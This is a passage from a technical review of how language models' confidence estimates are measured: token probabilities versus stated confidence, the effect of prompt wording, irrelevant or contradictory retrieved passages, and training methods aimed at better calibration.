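| "Answer:" slot | Which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013? | Answer: |
| "Guess:" slot | A request for a short guess and its probability, then the question | Guess: |

The model itself wrote "Idaho" only in the "Guess:" slot. These are the averages over the 20 combinations:

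| Context | Mean token score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare question | 0.149 | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| "Answer:" slot | 0.185 | 0.297 | 0.549 |
| "Guess:" slot | 0.732 | 0.308 | 0.757 |

The average ECE is almost the same after the bare question as in the "Guess:" slot, but the errors go in opposite directions. The mean token score was below accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations after the bare question, and above accuracy in all 20 in the "Guess:" slot. Which context looks better calibrated therefore depends on how often the model is right. If accuracy is 70%, a typical score of 0.73 is nearly perfect and 0.15 is far too low, but if accuracy is 25%, 0.15 is the better score. The "Guess:" slot gave the lower ECE in 8 of the 10 combinations with accuracy above one half, and in none of those with accuracy below one half.

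Verbalized confidence stayed the same throughout, with an average ECE of 0.433 and AUROC of 0.702. Its average AUROC was higher than that of the token score measured after the bare question, but lower than that of the token score measured in the "Guess:" slot. Which score was better changed in 8 of the 20 individual combinations under ECE and in 8 of the 20 under AUROC, counting only changes that the confidence intervals support. Earlier studies could therefore have reached contradictory conclusions even with identical models and answers.

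The change in AUROC is more informative than the change in the average score because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Rescaling the scores can't change it, and it rises only if some right answers move above wrong ones. The token score's AUROC was higher in the "Guess:" slot in all 20 combinations, so the context changed which answers got higher probabilities than others. Someone who had tested only the bare question, where the score did little better than chance, might have concluded that the models' probabilities contain almost no information about correctness.

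### Which part of the prompt matters

The "Guess:" slot differs from the "Answer:" slot in several ways. To separate the effects of these differences, Kim and Kang built up the user's message in steps and tried each version with each label at the start of the reply.

| User's message | AUROC, "Answer:" | AUROC, "Guess:" | Mean score, "Answer:" | Mean score, "Guess:" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 0.549 | 0.611 | 0.185 | 0.229 |
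| Instruction to give only a short guess | 0.722 | 0.719 | 0.562 | 0.582 |
| Full prompt without the request for a probability | 0.742 | 0.759 | 0.608 | 0.663 |
| Full prompt | 0.709 | 0.757 | 0.612 | 0.732 |

Most of the gain in AUROC comes with the instruction to give only a short guess. When the prompt included the "Guess:" label, also asking for a probability raised the average score but barely changed the ranking. The effect of each change to the prompt depends on the order in which the changes are made, so one can't assign each part of the prompt a fixed share of the total effect.

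A likely reason is that a chat model given only a question tends to reply in a sentence, though the experiment doesn't test this directly. The probability that its reply begins with "Idaho" then depends on how likely it is to answer so briefly, as well as how likely it is to choose Idaho. The instruction largely settles the format, so the remaining differences come mainly from the choice of answer. Two other results fit this explanation. When the models were given lettered options and answered with a letter, changing the context moved the comparison of AUROCs by only 0.043 on average. The change was also smaller than in the main test for base models, which haven't learned to reply like an assistant, though the researchers had to discard most of the answers from three of the five base models because they weren't in the requested format.

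An answer also scores higher under the prompt that produced it. Kim and Kang collected a second set of answers with the instruction that asked only for a short guess. When both sets were scored after the bare question, their average token scores differed by only 0.008. When both were scored in the "Guess:" slot, the answers written there scored 0.187 higher. A threshold set on a model's own answers would therefore be too strict for answers from elsewhere.

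Wording had a similar effect. When a model answered correctly, the token score of its own answer in the "Guess:" slot averaged 0.833, while the dataset's reference answer to the same questions averaged 0.460. The score was a geometric mean, so the difference isn't simply a penalty for more tokens.

Changing the estimator of calibration error shifted the comparison between verbalized and token scores by at most 0.027 on average, while changing the context shifted it by 0.287. Stricter grading, which required an exact match with an accepted answer, shifted it by 0.181 after the bare question but by only 0.005 in the "Guess:" slot.

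Context has a large effect, but it probably doesn't explain the disagreement over meaning. Xia and colleagues told their models to give only the answer, and Nakkiran and colleagues showed theirs five examples in the desired style, so neither study relied on token scores after a bare question. A more promising explanation is that the two studies measured confidence in different things.

### Ratings of supplied answers

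Kim and Kang also varied the answer while keeping the question and prompt fixed. They placed an answer they chose after "Guess:" and let the model write only the probability. As a check, they inserted the model's own answer the same way, which changed its average confidence by at most 0.022 in any combination.

| Comparison | Average difference in stated confidence |
|---|---|
| Main form minus first listed alternative, both right (TriviaQA) | +0.114 |
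| The same, only where the two strings differ | +0.152 |
| Right answer minus another model's wrong answer | +0.056 |
| Model's own wrong answer minus another model's wrong answer | +0.044 |
| Right answer minus the model's own wrong answer | −0.008 |
| Model's own right answer minus a differently written main form | +0.005 |

On TriviaQA, confidence differed more between two forms of the right answer than between the right answer and a plausible wrong one. The right answer's main form got 0.074 more confidence than the wrong answer, while its first alternative form got 0.019 less.

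However, not every rewording lowers confidence. When a model's own correct answer was worded differently from the dataset's main form, the model gave both about the same confidence. The main form matched the models' own correct answers in 77% of cases and the first alternative in only 18%, so the models may give lower confidence to forms they would rarely use. This fits the high stability that Xia and colleagues found among wordings the models had produced themselves.

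Comparing right and wrong answers to the same question is close to the test that the sensitivity metric lacked. The right answer got more confidence than the wrong one in 32% of pairs, the same in 46% and less in 22%. Counting each tie as half a success gives a rate of 55%, compared with 50% for guessing. But verbalized confidence had an AUROC of 0.702 when Kim and Kang compared the models' own answers across questions. Much of that AUROC may come from recognizing easy questions rather than from judging answers, although the two figures come from different sets of answers.

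The test was also hard, since it used only questions that at least one other model had got wrong, and the tested models answered only 24% of them correctly. Models that don't know the right answer can't be expected to favor it, but they should then have low confidence in both answers. Their average confidence was about 0.8 for each, and two incompatible answers can't both be 80% likely. The small margin isn't mainly due to mislabelled answers either, because it was still only 0.083 for wrong answers that the benchmark itself lists as wrong.

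When the supplied answer came from a random other question, confidence dropped to an average of 0.183. A drop this large shows that the models took the answer into account, although these questions tended to be easier, which may have helped the models reject the answer. The models were far better at telling an absurd answer from a plausible one than at telling a right answer from a plausible wrong one.

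### Answers attributed to the user

In that experiment, every supplied answer appeared in the model's own reply. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* tested whether this position affects the model's confidence. The researchers presented each of the four options of MMLU questions either as the model's reply or as part of the user's message, then asked the model how likely the option was to be correct. They used six open instruction-tuned models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families.

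Average confidence was higher when the option was in the model's reply, by 0.158 for P(True), 0.181 for stated percentages and 0.268 for phrases such as "somewhat high". For stated percentages, the difference was 0.015 in the 70-billion-parameter Llama but 0.354 in the 30-billion-parameter Qwen. The effect also appeared on open questions, averaging 0.075 to 0.196 on a version of MMLU without listed options.

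The researchers call this an "ownership bias" and suggest that a model is more confident in an answer because it gave that answer. This would be the opposite of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users. But one prompt asked about "your answer" and the other about "the answer", so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the answer's position from the effect of the question's wording. The researchers also inserted all four options in turn, so the model hadn't chosen most of these answers itself.

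Kim and Kang's models gave their own wrong answers 0.044 more confidence than another model's. Attribution can't explain this difference, because both answers appeared in the same place and the prompt didn't identify who had written them. The models may simply rate an answer as more credible when they would give it themselves.

The paper recommends presenting a model's answer as the user's before asking for confidence, which cut average ECE for stated percentages from 0.608 to 0.429. Almost any drop in confidence would have helped, because the models were overconfident and only one option in four is right. Even with this change, the average Brier score was 0.352, worse than the 0.188 that would come from stating 25% for every option.

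### Showing the alternatives

Researchers can also vary whether a model sees alternative answers. In *Mind the Confidence Gap*, Chhikara (2025) had six models answer 4,326 short factual questions from SimpleQA, first without options and then with the right answer and three plausible wrong ones in random order. ECE was lower for every model with the options, and Chhikara concludes that answer choices improve calibration by giving the model external constraints.

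A simpler explanation seems to fit the figures. If a model is overconfident at every level of confidence, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy + ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.35 → 0.73 | 0.450 → 0.037 | 0.80 → 0.77 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.20 → 0.65 | 0.612 → 0.165 | 0.82 → 0.82 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.05 → 0.44 | 0.810 → 0.361 | 0.86 → 0.80 |

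The sum is only an approximation, since the models were sometimes underconfident at low confidence levels. Still, average confidence seems to have stayed near 0.8 while accuracy rose to about that level. The right answer was also listed among the wrong ones, so even a model that guessed would score 25%. The experiment therefore doesn't show that seeing rival answers made the models judge their own more carefully.

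### A share of samples and a rating of one answer

Nakkiran and colleagues measured confidence as the share of sampled answers that had the most common meaning. The researchers grouped the answers by meaning, so this measure depends on meaning by construction. They never asked a model to judge an answer, whereas Xia and colleagues scored one given answer at a time.

Shares have to add up to 1, so one answer can gain only if others lose. Separate ratings have no such limit. Invented figures for the rodeo question show how one model could produce both findings:

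| Answer | Share of 50 samples | Stated confidence when supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Wyoming | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Texas | 0.10 | 0.80 |

If the top answer is right on 70% of questions like this, the model is semantically calibrated. Even so, the confidence it states is nearly the same for Idaho and Texas, and its stated confidences add up to 2.45. Its training need not make the number it writes match how often it would give that answer. *CALIBER* similarly distinguishes confidence before answering from confidence after answering, and its method trains the two with different targets.

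*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* contains evidence that this happens in real models. The same paper measured the probability of each option's letter, which is the share the letter would have in a very large sample at a temperature of 1. It also asked for P(True) and a stated percentage for every option. These are the average ECEs over all options for the six models before and after instruction tuning:

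| Version | Letter probabilities | P(True) | Stated percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.39 |
| Instruction-tuned, in chat format | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.61 |

On the same questions, the same base models look well calibrated by the probabilities they assign to answer letters and badly calibrated by the percentages they state. Switching measures made a larger difference than instruction tuning did. Wang and colleagues' results for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 show a similar contrast between agreement among sampled answers and stated confidence.

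The design of the comparison partly favors letter probabilities. When they add up to 1 over four options, they average 0.25, which is the share of options that are right. Stated percentages can all be too high at once, and a model that stated 86% for every option would have an ECE of 0.61. But letter probabilities aren't automatically calibrated, since those from the instruction-tuned models have an ECE of 0.22.

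The distinction between shares and ratings doesn't explain why P(True) was much better calibrated than stated percentages, since both rate a single supplied answer and neither requires the ratings to add up to 1. P(True) was also more sensitive in Xia and colleagues' tests. Together, these results suggest that the models can use more information about a supplied answer than appears in the number they write.

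The two lines of research also differ in the models they used. Nakkiran and colleagues found reliable calibration only in base models that answered without first reasoning, while the evidence that stated confidence does not depend on the answer comes mostly from instruction-tuned models. None of these studies ran a direct test, which would sample a model's answers, give each distinct meaning back to the same model to rate, and compare each rating with the share of samples that had that meaning.

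### The models tested

| Study | Models | What the study scored |
|---|---|---|
| Nakkiran and colleagues | Open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, base and instruction-tuned | Shares of sampled answers |
| Xia and colleagues | Open models with 7 to 123 billion parameters, and GPT-4o | One answer at a time |
| Kim and Kang | Five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and four with up to 72 billion | One answer at a time |
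| *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* | Six open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, and GPT-5.2 | Letter probabilities and ratings of single options |
| Chhikara | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4 Turbo and three small open models | Confidence with and without listed options |

None of these studies tested a frontier model released in 2026. The newest closed model was GPT-5.2, which was tested only for attribution on MMLU. Its confidence was higher for answers in its own reply, by 0.076 when measured with P(True), 0.112 with stated percentages and 0.222 with phrases. These differences are smaller than the open models' averages but in the same direction.

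The newest model Kim and Kang tested, Qwen3.5 9B, is from 2026, but it is small and they ran it with reasoning turned off. They say they didn't test closed models or reasoning before the answer. Among the models they tested, size alone didn't remove the effect of context. In Qwen2.5 72B, moving from the bare question to the "Guess:" slot shifted the comparison between verbalized and token scores by 0.337 under ECE and 0.288 under AUROC, more than the averages for the smaller models.

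## What irrelevant and contradictory passages do to confidence, and what they should do

Findings about unhelpful passages also depend on how researchers measure confidence. Soudani and colleagues found lower uncertainty on PopQA after adding an irrelevant document, and *NOVA* reports slightly higher stated confidence when irrelevant passages accompanied the right one. But Zhou and colleagues found widely scattered confidence and more refusals when no passage helped, and in *URAG*, Nguyen, Dang and colleagues (2026) found that irrelevant documents made models less certain on two of three tasks. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers counted changed answers and refusals differently. The researchers also disagree about what a model should do when passages contradict its answer or each other.

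### Kept and changed answers

Under Soudani and colleagues' fifth axiom, if a model keeps its answer after reading an irrelevant passage, its uncertainty should stay about the same. For example, if a model says Darwin wrote *The Origin of Species* both with and without an unrelated passage, the passage has given it no reason to become more or less sure.

To test this, the researchers added a randomly chosen document to each question. The table gives average predictive entropy without and with the document. The last column covers only the questions where the model kept its answer.

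| Model and dataset | All questions | Same answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, PopQA | 1.29 → 1.11 | 0.90 → 0.91 |
| Llama 2, Natural Questions | 1.98 → 1.92 | 2.07 → 2.25 |
| Llama 2, TriviaQA | 1.14 → 1.42 | 0.87 → 1.16 |
| Mistral, PopQA | 1.51 → 0.94 | 1.01 → 1.09 |
| Mistral, Natural Questions | 1.98 → 1.28 | 2.23 → 1.78 |
| Mistral, TriviaQA | 0.96 → 1.08 | 0.66 → 0.78 |

On PopQA, Llama 2's average uncertainty fell, but on questions where it kept its answer, uncertainty rose slightly, from 0.897 to 0.909. The overall fall therefore came from questions where it changed its answer. For example, if Llama 2 kept its answer on 30% of questions, average uncertainty on the other 70% would have fallen from 1.46 to 1.20.

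The other measures mostly show the same pattern. Across seven measures and three datasets, Llama 2's uncertainty about kept answers rose in 19 of 21 comparisons. Fifteen of these rises were statistically significant, and neither of the two falls was. On TriviaQA, predictive entropy rose for both models even when averaged over all questions. The main exception is Mistral on Natural Questions, where all four measures based on token probabilities fell for kept answers.

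Soudani and colleagues report that Mistral satisfied the fifth axiom on PopQA with all seven measures, which means only that none of the changes was statistically significant. But one measure, based on how far the sampled answers lie from their center, rose from 0.059 to 0.362. Even a change that large could fail to reach significance if Mistral kept few of its answers, so the result is weak evidence that its uncertainty stayed the same.

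Differences between the prompts may also explain some of the falls in uncertainty. Without a document, the model was asked only to answer the question, but with one, it was asked to answer in at most ten tokens, using either the document or its own memory. Kim and Kang found that asking for only a short guess can triple the average token score, and shorter answers also have fewer ways to differ from one another. This change in instructions could therefore have lowered uncertainty on its own, in which case the irrelevant document may have raised uncertainty about kept answers by more than the table shows.

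Rewording further complicates the comparison. The researchers counted two answers as the same only if they matched token for token, so a model that went from "the state of Idaho" to "Idaho" would count as having changed its answer. Since the prompt with a document included a request for brevity, some of the "changed" answers may differ only in wording.

### Refusals and helpful passages

Zhou and colleagues used passages that were much harder to dismiss than random documents. They sorted questions into four groups by how reliably the model answered them without passages. On the best-known questions, agreement among samples without passages was high but slightly lower than accuracy. With ten unhelpful passages, agreement varied widely in every group. On the best-known questions, confidence became less consistently high, but accuracy fell even further.

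For the two groups of questions the models knew least about, however, the answers they still gave were right more often with unhelpful passages than without any. The researchers suggest that noise can have unexpected effects. Part of the gain could come from how they formed the groups, because a question the model got wrong by chance in the original samples would go into a low group, and the model might get it right under any new prompt. For the same reason, accuracy in the top group would tend to fall. Refusals could also raise accuracy if the model refused the questions it was most likely to get wrong.

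The effect also depended on how the researchers measured confidence. They asked for stated confidence in four ways, and with both models all four had a lower (better) Brier score with ten unhelpful passages than with none. When they instead calculated confidence from how the sampled answers divided, the Brier score got worse in five of six comparisons.

Whether confidence appears to rise or fall can also depend on how researchers count refusals, which these Brier scores omit. Suppose a model states a confidence of 0.80 in every answer. When given irrelevant text, it refuses to answer 36% of the questions, about the same share as Qwen, and states 0.85 for the rest. Its average confidence rises to 0.85 if researchers leave out the refusals, but falls to 0.54 if they count them as zero.

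In Soudani and colleagues' study, by contrast, repeated refusals would count as agreement under the similarity measures, and so as low uncertainty. Repeated refusals could therefore count as confidence in one study and be excluded from the results in another.

The *NOVA* test always included the right passage, so the answer was available even when irrelevant passages distracted the model. That may be why stated confidence rose slightly there, whereas Zhou and colleagues' models often refused when nothing in the input answered the question. The studies also used different models and questions, which could also help explain the difference.

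### Irrelevant documents and prediction sets

Nguyen and colleagues avoided refusals by using multiple-choice questions. They measured uncertainty with conformal prediction, a statistical method that gives a set of options instead of a single answer. They chose the cutoff for including an option so that the set contains the right one about 90% of the time. The sets are small when a model can reliably pick out the right option, so larger sets mean greater uncertainty.

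One of their two ways of building the set uses the probability $p_c$ that the model gives to each option $c$:

$$S = \{c : 1 - p_c \le \hat{q}\}$$

To find $\hat{q}$, they computed 1 minus the probability of the right option for each question in a separate group with known answers, and took roughly the 90th percentile. They averaged the sizes of the resulting sets of answer options with the sizes from a second rule, which adds up probabilities from the most likely option downward.

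In the main noise test, the researchers added ten irrelevant documents to the ten that a search system had retrieved for each question. In ODEX, the model must supply the missing code in a Python function. In LCA, it must give the message that best describes a change to a program, and in DialFact, it must judge whether evidence supports a claim made in conversation. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B with the simplest retrieval method before the irrelevant documents were added, followed by the general effect of adding them.

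| Task | Accuracy without → with retrieval | Average set size without → with retrieval | Effect of ten irrelevant documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODEX | 0.88 → 0.86 | 1.66 → 1.69 | Little change |
| LCA | 0.21 → 0.76 | 4.64 → 2.46 | Lower accuracy and certainty with most methods |
| DialFact | 0.47 → 0.72 | 2.55 → 2.05 | Lower accuracy and certainty with most methods |

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that irrelevant text matters less when the model already has strong parametric knowledge. ODEX fits this explanation, but it is also the only one of the three tasks on which retrieval didn't help. Irrelevant documents may have mattered less there because the model wasn't using any retrieved evidence that they could obscure. Three tasks are too few to separate the two explanations, and LCA has only 82 test questions.

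A larger set also doesn't mean that the model has become less confident. Suppose a model always gives one of three options a probability of 0.90 and the other two 0.05 each. If its top option is right 95% of the time, a set containing only that option is enough for 90% coverage. If irrelevant documents reduce its accuracy to 60%, the cutoff must drop to 0.05 to reach the same coverage, so every set contains all three options. The average set size rises from 1 to 3, but the model's confidence in its top option is still 0.90.

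Set size therefore measures how useful the probabilities are once someone has checked them against known answers. The larger sets in this study are compatible with the higher stated confidence in *NOVA*, because a model can be surer of its answers and still need larger sets if more of those answers are wrong.

In another test, the researchers replaced all the DialFact and ODEX documents with text about healthcare. They also showed the model its own earlier confidence scores, both with and without retrieval. On DialFact, three of the retrieval methods lowered accuracy from 0.43 to between 0.31 and 0.34, about chance for three options, while average set size rose only from 2.55 to between 2.59 and 2.69. On ODEX, accuracy with the same methods hardly changed, and average set size rose from 1.52 to between 1.55 and 1.67. These differences are small and each task had only about 200 questions,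 but there is no sign that irrelevant text made the models' probabilities more useful.

Retrieving more documents didn't consistently increase certainty either. With one method, going from 10 to 500 documents on Olympiad mathematics cut accuracy from 0.40 to 0.24 and raised average set size from 3.69 to 3.83. On LCA, the same increase left accuracy at 0.73 and reduced set size from 2.38 to 2.16.

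### What a contradiction should do

The second axiom in Soudani and colleagues' study requires confidence to fall when a model keeps an answer that the retrieved text contradicts, assuming that the text is true and consistent. *NOVA* makes neither assumption and proposes three rules:

| Rule | When it applies | The answer and confidence should be about the same as with |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict independence | At least one passage supports a wrong answer | No passages |
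| Noise invariance | Some passages are irrelevant | Only the other passages |
| Parametric fallback | No passage supports the right answer | No passages |

The reason given for the first rule is that a model can't reliably tell whether outside evidence is correct, so when passages conflict, it should fall back on its parametric knowledge.

Suppose that, without any passages, a model answering the rodeo question gives Idaho a probability of 0.70, Wyoming 0.20 and Texas 0.10. A search then returns one passage, which names Wyoming. If the model still answers "Idaho", its confidence in that answer should be below 0.70 according to the second axiom. Under the conflict rule, it should stay at about 0.70, because the passage supports a wrong answer.

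Both norms have trouble with this case. If the passage is certain to be true, as the axiom assumes, confidence in Idaho should fall to 0, and a model that treated the passage as certain would drop that answer. The conflict rule applies only because Wyoming is wrong. If the hall of fame were in Wyoming, the passage would be correct and the model should follow it. A model that lacks the correct answer can't distinguish these two situations.

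But a model can detect when passages disagree with each other. The training examples for the conflict rule pair the right passage with at least one that contradicts it. The axioms exclude such cases, so the two norms don't conflict there.

How far confidence should move depends on how reliable the passages are. Suppose a passage names the right state 90% of the time and each of the two wrong states 5% of the time. For the passage naming Wyoming, multiplying each state's prior by the chance of seeing that passage gives

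$$0.70 \times 0.05 = 0.035, \quad 0.20 \times 0.90 = 0.180, \quad 0.10 \times 0.05 = 0.005$$

for Idaho, Wyoming and Texas. Dividing by the total gives Idaho 0.16 and Wyoming 0.82. If passages were right 60% of the time, Idaho would have 0.50. It would keep its 0.70 only if they were right one third of the time, no better than choosing a state at random.

The next table applies the 90% figure to several sets of passages, on the assumption that their errors are independent.

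| Passages | Idaho by Bayes' rule | Second axiom, if the model keeps Idaho | Conflict rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| One names Wyoming | 0.16 | Below 0.70 | About 0.70 |
| One names Idaho, one Wyoming | 0.77 | Doesn't apply | About 0.70 |
| One names Idaho, two Wyoming | 0.16 | Doesn't apply | About 0.70 |

Falling back on parametric knowledge works well when the evidence is evenly balanced. The passages for Idaho and Wyoming cancel out, and confidence in Idaho rises slightly only because neither passage names Texas. But when two passages support one answer and only one supports another, falling back discards useful evidence.

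That conclusion depends on the two Wyoming passages being independent. If both copied the same mistaken website, they should count as one, and confidence in Idaho should be 0.77 again. In the controlled test in *NOVA*, Gemini wrote both contradictory passages to mislead. Following the majority could do badly on that test and still do well with ordinary search results. But this wouldn't justify Llama 3.1's stated confidence of 80% when three passages named three different planets, because there was no majority to follow.

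Passages can also seem to conflict when they don't. Nguyen and colleagues illustrate overconfidence with the question of whether pregnant women can drink coffee. One document states that coffee is safe in pregnancy, and the other that too much can be risky. Both can be true if the first means moderate amounts. The best response then combines them in a qualified answer, rather than lowering confidence in "yes" or ignoring both documents.

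There is some evidence that confidence should depend on whether the passages support the model's final answer. Soudani and colleagues adjusted each uncertainty score $U$ after retrieval as follows:

$$U_{\text{adjusted}} = \bigl(1.20 - 0.05\,E - 0.05\,R_1 - 0.90\,R_2\bigr)\,U$$

Here $E$ measures how similar the model's answer without passages is to its answer with them, $R_1$ measures how well the passages support the original answer, and $R_2$ measures how well they support the final one. All three range from 0 to 1. If the model changes its answer and the passages support only the new one, its uncertainty is multiplied by 0.30. If the passages support neither answer, its uncertainty is multiplied by 1.20.

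The researchers chose the weights by trying many combinations on separate questions. When a fact-checking model supplied $R_1$ and $R_2$, the adjustment raised the AUROC of Llama 2's semantic entropy on PopQA from 0.638 to 0.725. Support from the passages therefore carried information about correctness that the original score did not capture.

Soudani and colleagues take the improvement as support for their axioms, because scores that satisfied the axioms more often also had higher AUROCs. But in this example, the second axiom held for 31.5% of questions both before and after the adjustment. On Natural Questions, that share fell from 33.8% to 32.5%, while AUROC rose from 0.675 to 0.759. A score can thus get much better at separating right answers from wrong ones without responding to contradictions as the axiom requires.

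### What an irrelevant passage should do

The fifth axiom and the noise rule mostly agree on irrelevant passages. Under both, confidence in an unchanged answer should stay about the same. This is right for a document chosen at random, since the choice has nothing to do with whether the answer is correct.

A failed search is different, because it can be evidence in itself. Suppose a model has a confidence of 0.40 in an answer. In the earlier example with this prior, the search was equally likely to return irrelevant text whether the answer was right or wrong. Now suppose it does so for 15% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. After an irrelevant result, confidence should be

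$$\frac{0.40 \times 0.15}{0.40 \times 0.15 + 0.60 \times 0.40} = \frac{0.06}{0.30} = 0.20$$

even though the text doesn't mention the answer.

This could happen if some questions concern obscure subjects, which search systems would find less about and models would more often get wrong. If the model's original confidence didn't fully reflect the obscurity, the failed search would add information. This argument is much weaker when another passage contains the answer, because the search has then succeeded. The noise rule is therefore easier to defend when irrelevant passages accompany a useful one than the fallback rule is when the search found nothing useful.

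Zhou and colleagues deliberately withheld the helpful passages, but nothing in the models' input indicated this. A model could reasonably lose some confidence if it treated the ten unhelpful passages as an ordinary search result. But that loss wouldn't justify refusing to answer well-known questions. With the same search system, a model that was 0.95 confident before the search should still be 0.88 confident after an irrelevant result.

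### Experiments that could settle the disputes

To find out what irrelevant text does to confidence, researchers would need to give the same models the same questions and instructions with no passage, a random passage, and an on-topic passage that doesn't answer the question. They would then repeat each condition with a helpful passage added. They should report confidence separately for kept answers, changed answers and refusals, counting a reworded answer as kept. If irrelevant text itself raises confidence, confidence in kept answers should rise whether or not a helpful passage is present. If the reported rises come from changed answers and refusals, confidence in kept answers should stay level or fall.

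How confidence should change depends on how often the search fails or returns false passages, so it has to be studied with real search results. Researchers could take all the answers in which a model had about 0.70 confidence without passages, sort them by what the search returned, and check how often the original answers were right in each group. If 70% were right when the passages disagreed, the model would be correct on average to fall back on its parametric knowledge and keep its confidence at about 0.70. If only 50% were right, its confidence in those answers should fall to 0.50. Checking the answers for which the search returned irrelevant passages would show whether a failed search should lower confidence. The results would apply only to that model, search system and type of question.

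## Whether training can make confidence follow the answer and the evidence

Researchers have tried to improve models' confidence estimates by training the models or by correcting their scores afterwards. Most of these methods lower ECE, but a lower ECE doesn't show what changed. A model may have learned to use information it already had about whether its answers were right, or it may have learned a habit that works only on questions and prompts like those in its training.

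### Information the model already has

A model's hidden states, the internal values from which it computes its output, often predict whether its answer is right better than its stated confidence does. *When Words Fall Short* (2026) compared stated confidence improved by reinforcement learning with an estimator that reads hidden states. The estimator's AUROC was 0.161 higher on the kind of data used for training and 0.078 higher on other data. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that predictors trained on hidden states did better, and that stated confidence was only modestly better after the model had answered than before.

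Training can bring some of this information into the stated number. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) gave a model that stated confidence $p$ a reward of $2p - p^2$ for a right answer and $-p^2$ for a wrong one. If the model's chance of being right is $q$, its average reward is

$$q(2p - p^2) - (1-q)p^2 = 2pq - p^2$$

which is highest at $p = q$, so the model does best by stating its true chance. After training, the model gave its wrong answers much lower confidence. The paper's analysis of hidden states fits the view that the signal already existed and training improved only its translation into a number, though it doesn't rule out that the model also learned something new.

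Whether training works can depend on small choices. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Gemma 3 4B learned to state the share of its ten sampled answers that had been right. The preregistered procedure failed, and training worked only after the researchers removed a filter on the training data. According to the paper, even this success doesn't show that the model's underlying ability to judge itself changed.

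In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudever (2026) trained ten open models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, how much probability they would give to the right option. The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic, and the researchers tested the models on whole topics left out of training. On those topics, the correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.73 after training, compared with 0.04 for the confidence the models stated before it.

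However, the trained confidence often followed something other than accuracy. Yax and colleagues call it output consistency, which is 1 minus the entropy of the model's answer probabilities divided by the highest possible entropy:

$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{H}{\ln M}$$

where $M$ is the number of options. Suppose a model gives one of four options a probability of 0.90 and divides the rest equally. Its consistency is 0.69 whether or not the favored option is right. But the probability of the right option is 0.90 in one case and 0.03 in the other.

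Yax and colleagues found that models learned to track consistency early in training and could do so across datasets. They learned to track accuracy later, and only on questions similar to the training data. On less familiar topics, they therefore gave high confidence to many questions they reliably got wrong. On medical questions, the trained confidence of Qwen3.5 9B had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. On arithmetic, where the test topics were closer to the training topics, the correlations were 0.84 and 0.99.

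Both explanations of successful training seem partly right. The models learned to report how evenly their own answers divided, which is information they already had. But they could recognize confident errors mostly on familiar kinds of questions.

### Ratings that depend on the answer

These predictors worked without an answer. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that a linear predictor explained about 75% of the variation in stated confidence at the position just after the answer, compared with about 20% just before it. If the model already evaluates its answer just after answering, training might make its stated confidence depend more on that evaluation.

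Seo and colleagues found that confidence ratings barely depended on the answer, and proposed a training method called ADVICE meant to correct this. They sampled 4,000 TriviaQA questions and kept those that the model answered correctly when it always chose the most likely next token. For each remaining question, they paired a right answer with a wrong one sampled from the same model.

Let $\mu_R$ and $\mu_W$ be the model's expected confidence in the right and the wrong answer. Two of the training penalties are

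$$\max\bigl(0,\ \delta - (\mu_R - \mu_W)\bigr) \quad\text{and}\quad |1 - (\mu_R + \mu_W)|$$

The first term penalizes the model unless its confidence in the right answer exceeds its confidence in the other answer by at least $\delta$. The second pushes the two confidences to add up to 1. The third pushes the two distributions of ratings apart, and the fourth preserves the model's ability to answer questions.

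Wang and Stengel-Eskin illustrate the problem behind the second penalty with a model that states 90% confidence in each of two birth years for the same actor. The two confidences add up to 1.8, so the penalty would be 0.8. Confidences of 0.9 and 0.1 would bring it to zero. A model that bases its confidence only on the question's difficulty can't do well on this training, because the question is the same for both answers.

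The table compares the models before and after this training. ConfTuner is another training method, which minimizes a version of the Brier score.

| Model and test | ECE before → after | AUROC before → after | AUROC with ConfTuner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, TriviaQA | 0.169 → 0.104 | 0.562 → 0.770 | 0.663 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, LogiQA | 0.538 → 0.230 | 0.505 → 0.579 | 0.544 |
| Mistral 7B, TriviaQA | 0.328 → 0.145 | 0.516 → 0.747 | 0.803 |
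| Mistral 7B, LogiQA | 0.518 → 0.356 | 0.521 → 0.593 | 0.631 |
| Gemma 2 9B, TriviaQA | 0.219 → 0.062 | 0.527 → 0.774 | 0.827 |
| Gemma 2 9B, LogiQA | 0.391 → 0.119 | 0.509 → 0.578 | 0.714 |

Lowering every rating could explain the fall in ECE but not the rise in AUROC, so the ratings became more informative. The improvement was much smaller on LogiQA, a set of logic questions not used in the training. ConfTuner had a higher AUROC for two of the three models, so the penalties that compare a right and a wrong answer aren't necessary for a large improvement.

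It is also unclear what the models learned from the training. They already favored the right answer to every training question, so they could have avoided the penalties by giving high ratings to answers they assigned high probability. Such a rating would depend on the answer, but it would still be high for a popular misconception. None of the penalties requires the model to give "Idaho" and "It's Idaho" the same rating.

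### Judging the support in the passages

The correction that Soudani and colleagues derived from their axioms does not require training the answering model. It multiplies the uncertainty after retrieval by $1.20 - 0.05E - 0.05R_1 - 0.90R_2$, where $E$ is the similarity between the answers with and without passages, and $R_1$ and $R_2$ are how much the passages support the original and final answers.

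Suppose the passages name Idaho, and the semantic entropy after retrieval is 3.0 in each of these cases:

| Answer without → with passages | $E$ | $R_1$ | $R_2$ | Factor | Corrected uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho → Idaho | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.295 | 0.89 |
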